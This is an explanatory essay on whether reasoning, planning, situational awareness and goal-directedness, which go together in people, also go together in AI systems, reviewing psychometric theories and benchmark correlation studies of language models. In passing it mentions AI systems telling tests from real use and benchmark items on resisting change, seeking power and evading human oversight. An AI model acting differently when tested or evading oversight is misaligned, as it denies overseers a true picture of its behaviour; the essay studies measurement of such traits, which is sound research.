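# Do human correlations between mental abilities mislead us about AI risk?

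## Which mental traits go together in people, and why?

Reasoning, planning, awareness of one's own situation and the pursuit of goals normally come together in people. Someone who can follow a long argument can usually also organise a journey, knows who and where they are, and keeps pursuing what they want. The bundling assumption is the belief, often unstated, that traits found together in people will also occur together in artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some accounts of how AI could cause great harm, some forecasts of its progress and some arguments for staying calm depend on that belief.

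People often infer intelligence from language. Eliza, a 1960s chatbot, did little more than match patterns in what users typed and repeat their words back to them, yet people credited it with intelligence and intentions. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, call this mistake the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy. The inference works well between people because what someone says draws on their knowledge, reasoning and goals, so listeners learn to judge these from speech. Alan Turing relied on the same link in 1950, when he proposed conversation as a test of machine intelligence. Mahowald and colleagues argue that the habit fails when the speaker is not human, because people formed it entirely on other people. They also warn against concluding that a model that reasons badly must be a bad model of language. In April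 2024 they judged language models' English grammar close to human level and their reasoning patchy. Their assessment of reasoning quickly became outdated, but it is still true that one strong ability is evidence of another only if something connects them.

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain the model on a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the values to reduce the difference between the prediction and the actual next token. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model attempts tasks or answers questions, people or programs score the results, and the values are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers compare finished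 models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Little of this resembles how children develop, which is one reason to ask whether mental abilities that go together in people also go together in language models.

### Four traits, and the gap between ability and inclination

Reasoning is drawing conclusions from information, including on unfamiliar problems. Planning is choosing and ordering actions in advance to reach a stated goal. Situational awareness is a system's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and its use of that knowledge. For an AI system, this includes telling a test from real use. Calling a system situationally aware does not mean it is conscious. Goal-directedness is the tendency to use available capabilities and resources to reach a goal.

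That last definition follows Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. It depends on the difference between a capability, which is what a system can do when it uses its abilities fully, and a propensity, which is what it tends to do. Everitt and colleagues gave language models a simulated set of blocks and a noisy measuring instrument that they could use any number of times. Most models estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task. They did much worse when the estimate was one step in building a tower, often because they took too few measurements. They had the ability but didn't use it fully. Everitt and colleagues therefore score goal-directedness against what a model's own abilities would allow, so a weak model that uses its abilities fully can outscore a strong one that doesn't.

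Psychologists make a similar distinction between ability and persistence in people. In an anagram persistence test, the experimenter gives someone sets of letters, some of which can't be rearranged into a word, and records how long the person keeps trying. In a progressive ratio task, each reward requires more work than the one before, and the score is the point at which the person stops. Either test can show a clever person giving up sooner than a slower one.

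Reasoning and planning are mostly capabilities, and goal-directedness is a propensity. Situational awareness has elements of both, since a person or a system can have the relevant knowledge and fail to act on it.

### Having a trait and varying in it

Psychologists have known for more than a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. People also know from everyday experience that practically every healthy adult can reason, plan, keep track of their situation and pursue a goal, at least well enough to manage daily life. This experience shapes expectations of AI more than the test correlations do, since few people have those in mind. A brilliant machine that doesn't know it is a machine seems odd to people because they have never met a brilliant person who knew so little about their own situation.

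Psychologists' finding that mental abilities correlate does not establish the everyday fact that people have these abilities together. If everyone in a population scored between 80 and 120 on both reasoning and planning, where zero means no ability, and the two scores varied independently, the correlation would be zero even though everyone had both traits. If instead half the population had both traits in equal measure and the other half had neither, the correlation would be perfect, but half the population could not plan. A trait that everyone has to the same degree cannot correlate with anything, because correlation measures how differences in one trait relate to differences in another. Situational awareness is roughly like this in people. Anyone fit to take an intelligence test knows that they are a person taking a test, so there would be little point in scoring that awareness.

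This confusion is an old one in psychology. In 1957, Lee Cronbach complained that one branch of the field studied how minds work, another studied how people differ, and the two took little notice of each other. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017), van der Maas, Kan and colleagues find that the division remains, and they trace many of psychology's mistakes to wrongly applying conclusions from one branch to the other. For example, practice explains much of the difference between good and bad chess players, but that does not explain how people play chess.

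Why healthy adults share the four traits is therefore a separate question, and the likely answer is that they belong to the same species. Their brains are built to much the same plan, their bodies need looking after, and during their long upbringing other people often correct them if they cannot plan or keep track of things. A language model has no such history, but it is trained on a vast body of text by people who do. We need experiments to find out whether that text can produce the same combination of traits.

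### Test scores that rise and fall together

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. A straight line predicts one score exactly from the other when r is 1 and is no help when r is 0. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on quite different mental tests all correlated positively. Psychologists call this the positive manifold, and *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, a study of a standard adult intelligence test, calls it one of the most replicated findings in psychology.

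Spearman explained the pattern with a general factor, called g in people, which is a single statistical dimension that covers much of the variation in a set of scores. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) both report that it usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests (variance is the standard measure of how much scores differ). The factor does not depend on one choice of tests. Krakauer cites work in which the g from one set of tests correlated above 0.95 with the g from sets that other psychologists had put together independently. It also predicts school results, job performance, income, health and length of life.

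A short formula shows how large the links between tests must be to produce such a share. When every pair in a set of K tests has the same correlation r,

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

Suppose we standardize the scores on K tests, and every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r. Each test contributes one unit of variance, for a total of K. The dimension that captures the most variance weights every test equally and captures 1 + (K − 1)r units. With ten tests and r = 0.4, that is 4.6 units out of 10, or 46%. The other nine dimensions capture 6% each, so the general factor is more than seven times as large as any of them.

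Yet 0.4 is a modest correlation. Either score accounts for only 16% of the variance in the other, and many people will be good at one test and mediocre at the other. A large general factor can therefore arise from fairly weak correlations. Its share of the variance also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.4, the general factor accounts for 52% of the variance with five tests and 46% with ten. Even with ten uncorrelated tests, the largest dimension accounts for 10%. Comparing a general factor in people with one in another population therefore requires taking the number of tests into account.

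### Three routes to the same correlation

Krakauer separates psychometric g, the pattern in the scores, from psychological g, a single capacity inside each person that would explain it. Most researchers accept the pattern, but they have argued for more than a hundred years about whether the capacity exists. The argument matters for AI because a pattern carries over to a new kind of system only if its cause does.

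On the common-cause view, g resembles temperature. Imprecise thermometers in the same room give roughly the same reading because the room's temperature affects them all. If two tests each correlate at 0.63 with the common cause and have nothing else in common, they correlate with each other at 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.4. Researchers have proposed many candidates for the cause, including processing speed, working memory capacity, attention control, and the functioning of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. The number of candidates is part of the problem with this view. Van der Maas and colleagues object that a century of research has produced no agreement on what g is, how it works in the brain or how it develops.

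In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed an alternative in which the mind contains many elementary "bonds" and every test draws on a sample of them. If each test uses ten independent processes and any two tests share four, their scores correlate at 0.4 without any general ability. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests are closely tied to g, which is strange if that tie depends on how broadly a test samples the bonds, and that brain damage can cause very specific losses. Another weakness was that Thomson never identified the bonds.

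Conway and colleagues defend a modern version, process overlap theory, which names the processes in outline. Processes that control attention, such as holding a goal in mind or resisting a distraction, are used in many kinds of test, while spatial and verbal processes are used in fewer. No single process is used in every item. The theory also holds that a person must meet each kind of demand separately to solve a problem. A strong spatial skill can make up for a weaker spatial skill, but not for a failure of attention. Suppose a person has a 90% chance of meeting a problem's spatial demands and a 50% chance of meeting its attentional demands. They solve the problem 45% of the time, and perfect spatial ability would raise that only to 50%. Because so many tests require attention, a weakness there lowers scores on all of them and looks like a lack of general ability.

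Van der Maas and colleagues have a third explanation, mutualism, which they adapted from models of ecosystems. Abilities start out separate and help each other grow: a larger vocabulary helps a child to reason, and better reasoning helps the child to pick up words. For two abilities x and y, their equation comes down to

growth rate of x = a·x·(1 − x/L) + a·m·x·y/L,

where a sets the pace, L is the limit that x would reach on its own, and m is the strength of the help from y. Growth stops when x = L + m·y, and the same holds for y with its own limit. Now give each person two limits that have nothing to do with one another, with equal spread across the population. A little algebra puts the correlation between the adult abilities at 2m/(1 + m²). With m at only 0.21 the result is, once again, 0.4. Van der Maas and colleagues report that with many abilities and equal links between them, the model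 yields exactly the same pattern of correlations as a single general factor does. Test scores from one moment in time therefore cannot settle which account is right.

Data on growth can do somewhat better. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* followed children, some of them with a language disorder, through three rounds of testing between the ages of 7 and 13. Children with larger vocabularies later gained more in non-verbal reasoning, and children with better non-verbal reasoning later gained more in vocabulary, with effects between 0.13 and 0.28. Other evidence is less certain. Ren and colleagues reported that associative learning and abstract reasoning reinforced each other in 160 Chinese schoolchildren, but a reanalysis, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, disputes that the data show this.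 Gilles Gignac, a critic of mutualism, has argued that the general factor is stable from about the age of three, too early for abilities to have strengthened each other over years. Van der Maas and Kan reply that his main premise is wrong. All three explanations could be partly true.

The three explanations lead to different expectations for a system built differently from a person. If a single resource drives human abilities, the obvious candidates for its counterpart in a language model are the size of the network and the amount of training. If either plays that role, abilities should rise together as developers increase it. If overlap is the cause, whether abilities go together in a model depends on which internal processes it uses for which tasks. A model that passes a reasoning test by means no person uses might need quite different means for planning. Mutualism describes how abilities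 develop as people grow up, so it applies to a model only if learning one thing makes the model better at another. Researchers can check this by training a model on the one and measuring the other. None of the three explanations justifies inferring a machine's planning ability from a human correlation. They are also theories of ability, and don't explain what a person is inclined to do with it.

### Where the traits come apart in people

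A dissociation is a case in which one trait is strong and another, usually found with it, is weak or absent. One example is global aphasia, a severe loss of language that usually follows a stroke. People with this condition can neither produce nor understand more than a handful of words. Mahowald and colleagues report that some of them can still play chess, do arithmetic, reason about cause and effect and handle complicated social situations. In brain scans of healthy adults, the regions that respond when people read or hear sentences show little or no response when people do sums, work through logic problems or read computer code. Language and thought therefore depend on largely separate brain systems, even though they occur together in nearly every adult.

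Brain damage can also impair planning while leaving measured intelligence high. The best-known patient, an accountant called EVR in the literature, lost parts of both frontal lobes to surgery. Newstead, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, recount that he kept an IQ of over 130 and did well on laboratory tests of mental control, yet could no longer do his job and needed hours for simple everyday tasks. Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, examined three people with injuries to the front of the brain who all scored above 112 on both the verbal and non-verbal parts of a standard intelligence test. The patients did badly when they had to divide 15 to 30 minutes among several easy jobs, and when they had to run a list of errands in a real shopping street. They typically spent too long on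 one thing. Poor memory and lack of motivation did not explain these failures. Shallice and Burgess thought the patients could form an intention but could not bring it back later without a cue from their surroundings.

The contrast appears even between two tests of planning. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* (Chau, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 patients with damage at the very front of the brain who were generally normal on a tower puzzle, a standard planning test with clear rules, but planned poorly when they had to arrange a trip for an imaginary couple within limits of cost and time. The paper also discusses a patient, Z.P., who had to respond to an occasional signal while doing another task. He could repeat the instructions accurately, but he missed the signal more often than healthy volunteers did.

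Single cases are vivid and can mislead. Newstead and colleagues went through 20,537 search results on this "frontal lobe paradox" and found 28 relevant documents. Six of the seven case studies dated from before 2000, and later articles tended to cite the same old cases or one another. Group comparisons are therefore more useful here than another case study. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) compared 32 patients with 30 healthy volunteers of similar age and schooling.

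In the Hotel task, a participant has nine minutes for three paper-sorting jobs, each too long to finish in that time, and must spend as much time as possible on each. A clock is within reach but faces away. The score is the total number of seconds by which the participant departs from an even split of 180 seconds per job. Patients were off by 335 seconds on average and volunteers by 158. The patients also had lower IQs (96 against 107), but the difference in scores remained after Smith and colleagues adjusted for IQ (p = 0.013, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about once in 77 tries). The patients differed widely from one another, so this kind of damage did not affect everyone in the same way.

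Smith and colleagues added a test of decisions in short stories about everyday life and a test of switching tasks after a long time on one. Patients had deficits on those too. But nearly all the correlations between the tests were too weak to distinguish from chance, so a patient's result on one test was a poor guide to the others. The deficits also did not trace back to any one brain network. Smith and colleagues infer that lifelike planning has many components and that a fault in any of them can impair performance. If so, "planning" is partly a convenient label, and a person's high score on one planning test is weak evidence of how they will do on another.

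Healthy people also show milder separations between mental abilities. Psychologists often divide mental control into three executive functions: updating working memory, inhibiting automatic responses, and shifting between tasks. *Binet's Error* gives correlations of 0.42 to 0.63 among the three, so they overlap but are distinct. Friedman, Miyake and colleagues (2006) compared each function with intelligence in *Not all executive functions are related to intelligence*. Only updating correlated highly with IQ, according to the University of Colorado's *Studies of Executive Cognitive Functioning*.

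Later work split the scores another way, into an ability common to all executive tasks and parts specific to updating or to shifting. *A cognitive neurogenetic approach to uncovering the structure of executive functions* reports how these correlated with intelligence in two samples. In the work of Friedman's group, the correlations were 0.51 for the common ability, 0.49 for the part specific to updating and −0.24 for the part specific to shifting. Among 924 young people who took a test of abstract reasoning, the corresponding values were 0.32, 0.14 and −0.07. The order is the same in both samples, but the sizes are quite different. People who shift easily did slightly worse on the intelligence measures, perhaps because holding firmly to one goal makes it harder to switch to another. Even the link with updating is in doubt. Frischkorn, von Bastian and Souza (2022), in *Individual differences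 in updating are not related to reasoning ability*, suspect that it is an artefact of how the tasks are scored. Scores for inhibition and shifting usually come from subtracting an easy condition from a hard one, which removes general ability, while the usual scores for updating still include it.

Propensities correlate less with intelligence than any of these abilities do. Studies that pool many samples generally find a correlation close to zero between intelligence and conscientiousness, the disposition to be orderly, dutiful and hard-working. Part of this gap is probably due to method, since personality questionnaires and intelligence tests differ in more than the trait they measure. Twin research has also found some connection between ability and behavior, with fewer problems such as substance use and attention deficits among people with better general executive ability. Still, a person's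 score on one capability usually predicts their other capabilities better than it predicts their propensities. Someone who infers a machine's persistence from its intelligence is therefore relying on the weakest of these human correlations.

### A correlation belongs to a population

Suppose that reasoning and planning ability both follow a bell curve among adults and correlate at 0.5. Consider someone who reasons three standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in 740 reaches. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread.) The best estimate of this person's planning is 0.5 × 3, or 1.5 standard deviations above average, which is well above most people but only half as far above average as their reasoning. Individuals scatter around that estimate with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87. About one in 24 people who reason this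 well will therefore plan at least as exceptionally as they reason, and about as many will plan worse than the average adult.

All of this holds only for the population r came from. Even within one species, the pattern can differ between groups. *The relations between personality, components of executive functions, and intelligence* notes that preschool children seem to have a single executive ability, while most studies of children around the age of ten find three. Mixing groups can also create a correlation even if neither group has one. For example, reasoning and planning might be unrelated within each of two equally large groups, with a standard deviation of 1 for both traits. If the second group averages two points higher on both, the traits correlate at exactly 0.5 in the combined population.

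This error is easy to make with collections of AI models. Krakauer stresses that these are not natural populations like those psychologists sample. Developers design each model to improve on the previous one, so later models are better at everything than early ones, which inflates the correlations between their scores. The models also learn from overlapping text, and laboratories work to raise scores on benchmarks they know in advance. If a system's reasoning score is three standard deviations above the human average, the human r gives no estimate of its planning ability. An estimate would require deciding which systems are of the same kind and then measuring r among them.

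## Do the test scores of AI systems rise and fall together?

Several research groups have applied psychologists' method to language models, treating each model as a person taking a set of tests. On standard benchmarks, nearly all the correlations between the models' scores are positive, and most are larger than the correlations between people's scores on human tests. These correlations are the strongest evidence that abilities go together in AI systems. How far they support the bundling assumption depends on what causes them.

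### A larger general factor than people have

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed scores from a public leaderboard of language models. They started with 3,862 models, many of them slight variants of one another, and cut the list to 591 reasonably distinct ones. Their 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, also more than is usual in people.

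Part of this gap arises because chance weakens correlations, and it affects AI scores less than human ones. Benchmarks often contain hundreds or thousands of questions, and models don't get tired or distracted, while human tests are shorter and noisier. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their tests may also have correlated more strongly because they covered a narrower range of abilities than a full human intelligence test, with nothing on spatial ability. But even the verbal parts of a standard human test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 with one another.

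The strength of the correlation between two tests is not closely tied to how similar their subjects are. The lowest correlation, 0.35, is between two short sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test. The highest, 0.99, is between a test of law and ethics and one that mixes general facts, computer security and marketing. Ilić and Gignac had expected four distinct groups of abilities beneath the general factor but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading. They avoid calling the general factor intelligence because a model may score well on all these tests by having learned the material rather than by solving new problems.

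Most of the 591 models were small and are now old. On average they solved 18% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Later studies of stronger models found much the same pattern. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations, which compare the order of the models and ignore the gaps between their scores. Across 15 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (One paragraph on Epoch's page swaps these last two figures, but the page's summary and Epoch's newsletter post *benchmark scores are well correlated* give them in this order.) A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as its rank on another coding test does.

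The pattern extends to tests that imitate paid work. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a leaderboard from 6 July 2026. Four of its 12 benchmarks measured professional or multi-step work, including banking and command-line tasks. Zhu had complete scores for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning-effort setting. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. The work benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another, and did not form a separate factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 common benchmarks.

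### Predicting one score from others

If abilities are linked, a model's results on some tests should predict its results on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to do this with a single number for each model. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ converts the result into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

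Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variance on average. The capability number also predicted how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete, accounting for 85% of the variance, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Ho and colleagues say that no single number captures what a model can do. They used one for simplicity, and it worked better than such a simple assumption might suggest.

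A stricter test is to predict a model's scores on tasks it has not yet attempted. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They used 55 of the models to learn how hard each question was and which questions the same models tended to get right. They then gave each remaining model 16 well-chosen questions and predicted its scores on 112 other tasks, with an average error under 7 percentage points. Some of this accuracy came from knowing how other models had done on those tasks, and the main analysis left out models trained to reason at length before answering. Even so, answers to 16 questions could not predict scores on so many other tasks this well if a model's abilities were unrelated.

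However, scores can be predicted well even if they don't all depend on a single ability. Krumdick and colleagues predicted scores better with several dimensions than with one. Zhu predicted scores on each of the four work benchmarks from scores on the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of those 11 scores accounted for 77% of the variance. Using three factors raised this to 81%, but the gain disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. One number therefore captures most of the difference between models on these tests, though more factors may capture a little more.

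### Two unrelated skills that both improve each year

A strong correlation can arise between skills that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose a sample of models came out at an even rate over seven years, and developers improved both coding and translation by one point a year. This trend alone gives each skill a variance of about 4. Suppose each model also departs from the trend in each skill, with a variance of 1, and its departure in coding is unrelated to its departure in translation. The two skills have only the trend in common, so

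r = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

Ten such skills would produce a general factor that explains 82% of the variance, more than the one Ilić and Gignac found. But among models released on the same day, a model's coding ability would not help predict its translation ability. Among models released within a single year, the trend would contribute a variance of only 1/12, and the correlation would fall to about 0.08.

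Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another benchmark includes only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other tests.

Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variance in the general factor. After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for date to remove the trend, the first factor's share of the variance that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop is uncertain because the study covered only 96 configurations, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5.

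Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 difficult language and reasoning tasks, whose scores had an average correlation of 0.64. After he removed the part of each score that model size predicted, the average was 0.48. That is close to the human figure, although these tasks are more alike than the parts of a human intelligence test. The apparent dominance of one factor can also depend heavily on the scale of the scores. In Kearns's original scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. When he rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the limits at 0 and 100%, the largest factor accounted for only 41%, whether or not he included size. But a similar rescaling of Zhu's data made the first factor larger.

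Whether to subtract the effect of size depends on the question. Size may be what makes abilities rise together, as a single resource would on the common-cause view of human intelligence, and subtracting its effect would then remove the link under study. An analysis of whether a much larger model will be better at both mathematics and coding should therefore leave size in. If the question is whether the model that is best at mathematics this year is also the best at coding, the analysis should subtract the effects of both size and date. The bundling assumption comes in both forms, and the evidence is stronger for the first, that larger models are better across abilities.

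The effects of shared training text and of developers' work on known benchmarks are harder to subtract. Many models are also closely related. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard and points out that many are adapted, merged or compressed versions of a small number of originals. Treating such entries as separate pieces of evidence makes a correlation look more certain than it is.

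Hardy and colleagues also compared six possible structures for the scores. The structure that best predicted held-back answers combined a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark. They report that as models get larger, improvement on one benchmark can even accompany worse performance on another. So there can be a strong general factor even if individual tests are exceptions.

### Has the general factor weakened?

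Krakauer followed the correlations over time. He collected published scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, because laboratories stop reporting old tests and rarely run new tests on old models. His main analysis used the 19 models with scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics, short programming problems and graduate-level science.

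Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. This sum, the first component, accounted for 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and repeated the analysis on what was left. The first component still accounted for 77%. If the five skills were related only because they all changed over time, it would have fallen to about 20%, or perhaps 40% by chance in so small a sample. So these five tests are linked even without the trend, though less strongly.

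To look for change, Krakauer divided the models into four periods and analysed each one separately, leaving out the science test.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 all the laboratories used the same method, larger networks and more data, so their models improved at everything together. Then they began to specialise. The last period includes the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. He suggests that this helped them more with hard mathematics and science than with recalling facts, so test scores began to vary along a second dimension.

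That may be right, but four models are too few to establish it. If four models took four tests and their scores were completely unrelated, the first component would still account for a little over 60% of the variance on average. We can therefore learn almost nothing from a result of 64% about how strong the general factor was in the last period. Krakauer acknowledges this. He checked his components by shuffling the scores thousands of times and seeing whether the real component was larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. The first component passed in all seven analyses that he could check this way, and a second component never did, but he could not run the check on the last period. The evidence for the earlier fall is somewhat better. With the science test included, the first component fell from 92% of the variance in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each.

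Saturation may also explain the decline. As models approach full marks on a test, more of the difference between their scores comes from luck and faulty questions. By the last period, leading models were scoring around 90% or more on the tests of general knowledge and grade-school mathematics. Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.9, but chance accounts for half the variance in each score. The scores will then correlate at only 0.45, close to the 0.43 of the last period, even though the abilities are as closely linked as before. Harder tests could show whether the correlation between the abilities had weakened or only the correlation between the scores.

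Krakauer also argues that, beneath the general factor, models gain one ability at the expense of another. After he removed the first component from the five core benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them were negative, and the average was −0.24. This negative average is not evidence of a trade-off, because removing the component produces nearly the same average by arithmetic alone. The component gives the five tests almost equal weight, so removing it makes each model's five remaining scores add up to about zero. A model that is above zero on one test must then be below it on others, and if the remaining variances are equal, the average correlation must be about −0.25. The pairs that remain positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate science (0.59), and grade-school mathematics with programming (0.53), so there may be two loose groups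 of skills under the general factor.

### One ability, or many that developers pay for

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers must do unrelated work to improve each one. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers invest in many abilities at once.

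AI has looked like each of these worlds at different times. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text from the web, but they beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

In a deep world, the correlations have a common cause of the kind that Spearman proposed for people. In a contingent world, they come from developers' budgets, which have no counterpart in human psychology. A trait that nobody is paying to improve could still improve along with everything else in a deep world, but there would be no reason to expect this in a contingent one.

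Epoch looked for signs of the contingent world with its own component analysis. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The first component accounted for about half the variance, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second was barely larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer or doing office tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this second component were all Anthropic's Claude models from 2024 and 2025, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

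Ho and colleagues saw a related pattern in the errors of their one-number formula. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a software engineering benchmark and worse on one that used images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Both analyses used Epoch's collection of scores, so this is not independent confirmation. The pattern does fit Anthropic's aim of building models that were good at coding. If coding and mathematics depended on a single ability, that effort should also have made the models exceptional at mathematics, and at the time it did not. The effect is small, though, compared with the general component. The choice of benchmarks also affects a model's overall standing, which is why Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* provides separate indices for fields such as software engineering and mathematics.

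Epoch sees stronger evidence for a contingent world in developers' spending. Developers invest heavily in specialised training material, including practice environments for particular industries. They would need less of it if general improvement raised performance in every area. But training on this material might also improve performance elsewhere, which experiments can test directly.

Epoch also suggests a test that doesn't require training a model. Researchers could find a benchmark that measures something unusual, make sure its questions weren't in the models' training data, and check whether the scores follow the general component, as they should in a deep world. But it is hard to know what counts as unusual, because developers rarely disclose what their models were trained on. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make abilities look more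 separate than they are.

The closest thing to such a test so far uses tasks from psychology laboratories. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) turned 13 of these tasks into text and gave them to 54 open models. The models' makers had little reason to train for them. In one task, the model reads a series of letters and says whether each matches the letter two or three places earlier. In another, it names the colour a word appears in and ignores the word itself. The first component accounted for 39% of the variance in scores, or an average correlation between tasks of roughly 0.34. It correlated strongly with model size (r = 0.80). After Hou and colleagues removed the effect of size, the first component accounted for 27%, or an average correlation of about 0.2.

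These links are far weaker than those between standard benchmarks, even though the models ranged from under half a billion to 141 billion parameters. Scores on all but one task were highly consistent, so noise does not explain the weak links. Some links found in people were almost absent in the models. For example, repeating strings of digits and matching earlier letters both draw on working memory, and scores on the two correlate at 0.32 in people but 0.08 in the models. Sorting the tasks into psychologists' categories, such as working memory and social reasoning, also did not reliably help predict how a new family of models would do.

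The results favour the contingent world, with reservations. Many of the models may have misunderstood some tasks, and they could still see the earlier letters, so the memory tasks did not test memory as they do in people. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, and some of the material may have been in the training data. Still, a weaker general factor remained on tasks developers had not targeted. Neither of Epoch's two worlds predicts this in its pure form, but a mixture would, with some ability carrying over between tasks and developers building much more of it piece by piece.

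### What the test sets leave out

All these correlations concern abilities that benchmarks measure, and most benchmarks measure knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six widely known test sets by the capabilities and propensities listed in the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. The researchers first tested the model's judgement against that of experts on a sample of 597 questions.

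Only 11 of the questions concerned a model's ability to reason about itself, and all of them came from a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Another 15 touched on pursuing goals, resisting change or seeking power, and 5 on acting autonomously. None dealt with evading human oversight. There were more questions on planning, but those 851 were still less than half of one per cent of the total. Prandi and colleagues left out tests of coding and mathematics, but those would have added little about a model's knowledge of its own situation.

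A large general factor cannot make up for this gap. Suppose the first component of five tests accounts for 90% of their variance, as in Krakauer's main analysis, and we add a sixth test that is uncorrelated with the others. The first component of all six still accounts for 75% of the variance. If the sixth test measured situational awareness, someone who saw only that percentage might wrongly conclude that situational awareness rises and falls with the other five abilities.

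Newer benchmarks, such as the work tasks in Zhu's study, require a model to take many steps towards a stated result. This takes planning and some persistence, but the benchmarks usually score only whether the model succeeded. A model that could have finished the job but stopped early gets the same mark as one that could never have done it. Because the scores mix goal-directedness with ability, no analysis of the correlations between scores can separate the two. Researchers have to measure what a model can do and how fully it uses that ability in separate experiments.

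## Does an AI system that reasons well also plan well and finish long tasks?

If one model usually beats another across benchmarks, we still don't know what either of them can do. Both might be excellent at mathematics and very bad at running an office. To find out whether a system that reasons well also plans well and finishes long tasks, we need to know how good it is at each of these. The obvious way to judge that is to compare it with people on the same tasks.

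### What jaggedness means

Jaggedness is unevenness in an AI system's abilities across tasks that people find about equally hard. Helen Toner's October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, traces the term to a study that Ethan Mollick co-wrote and credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with popularising it. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) dates that study to 2023. The study found that how hard a task seemed to office workers did not predict whether AI could do it. Hans Moravec had described this kind of unevenness in 1988, when he noted that high-level reasoning took computers relatively little computation compared with basic perception.

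Toner, who works at a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the best models of 2024 answered about half of a set of PhD-level questions correctly. The same models struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

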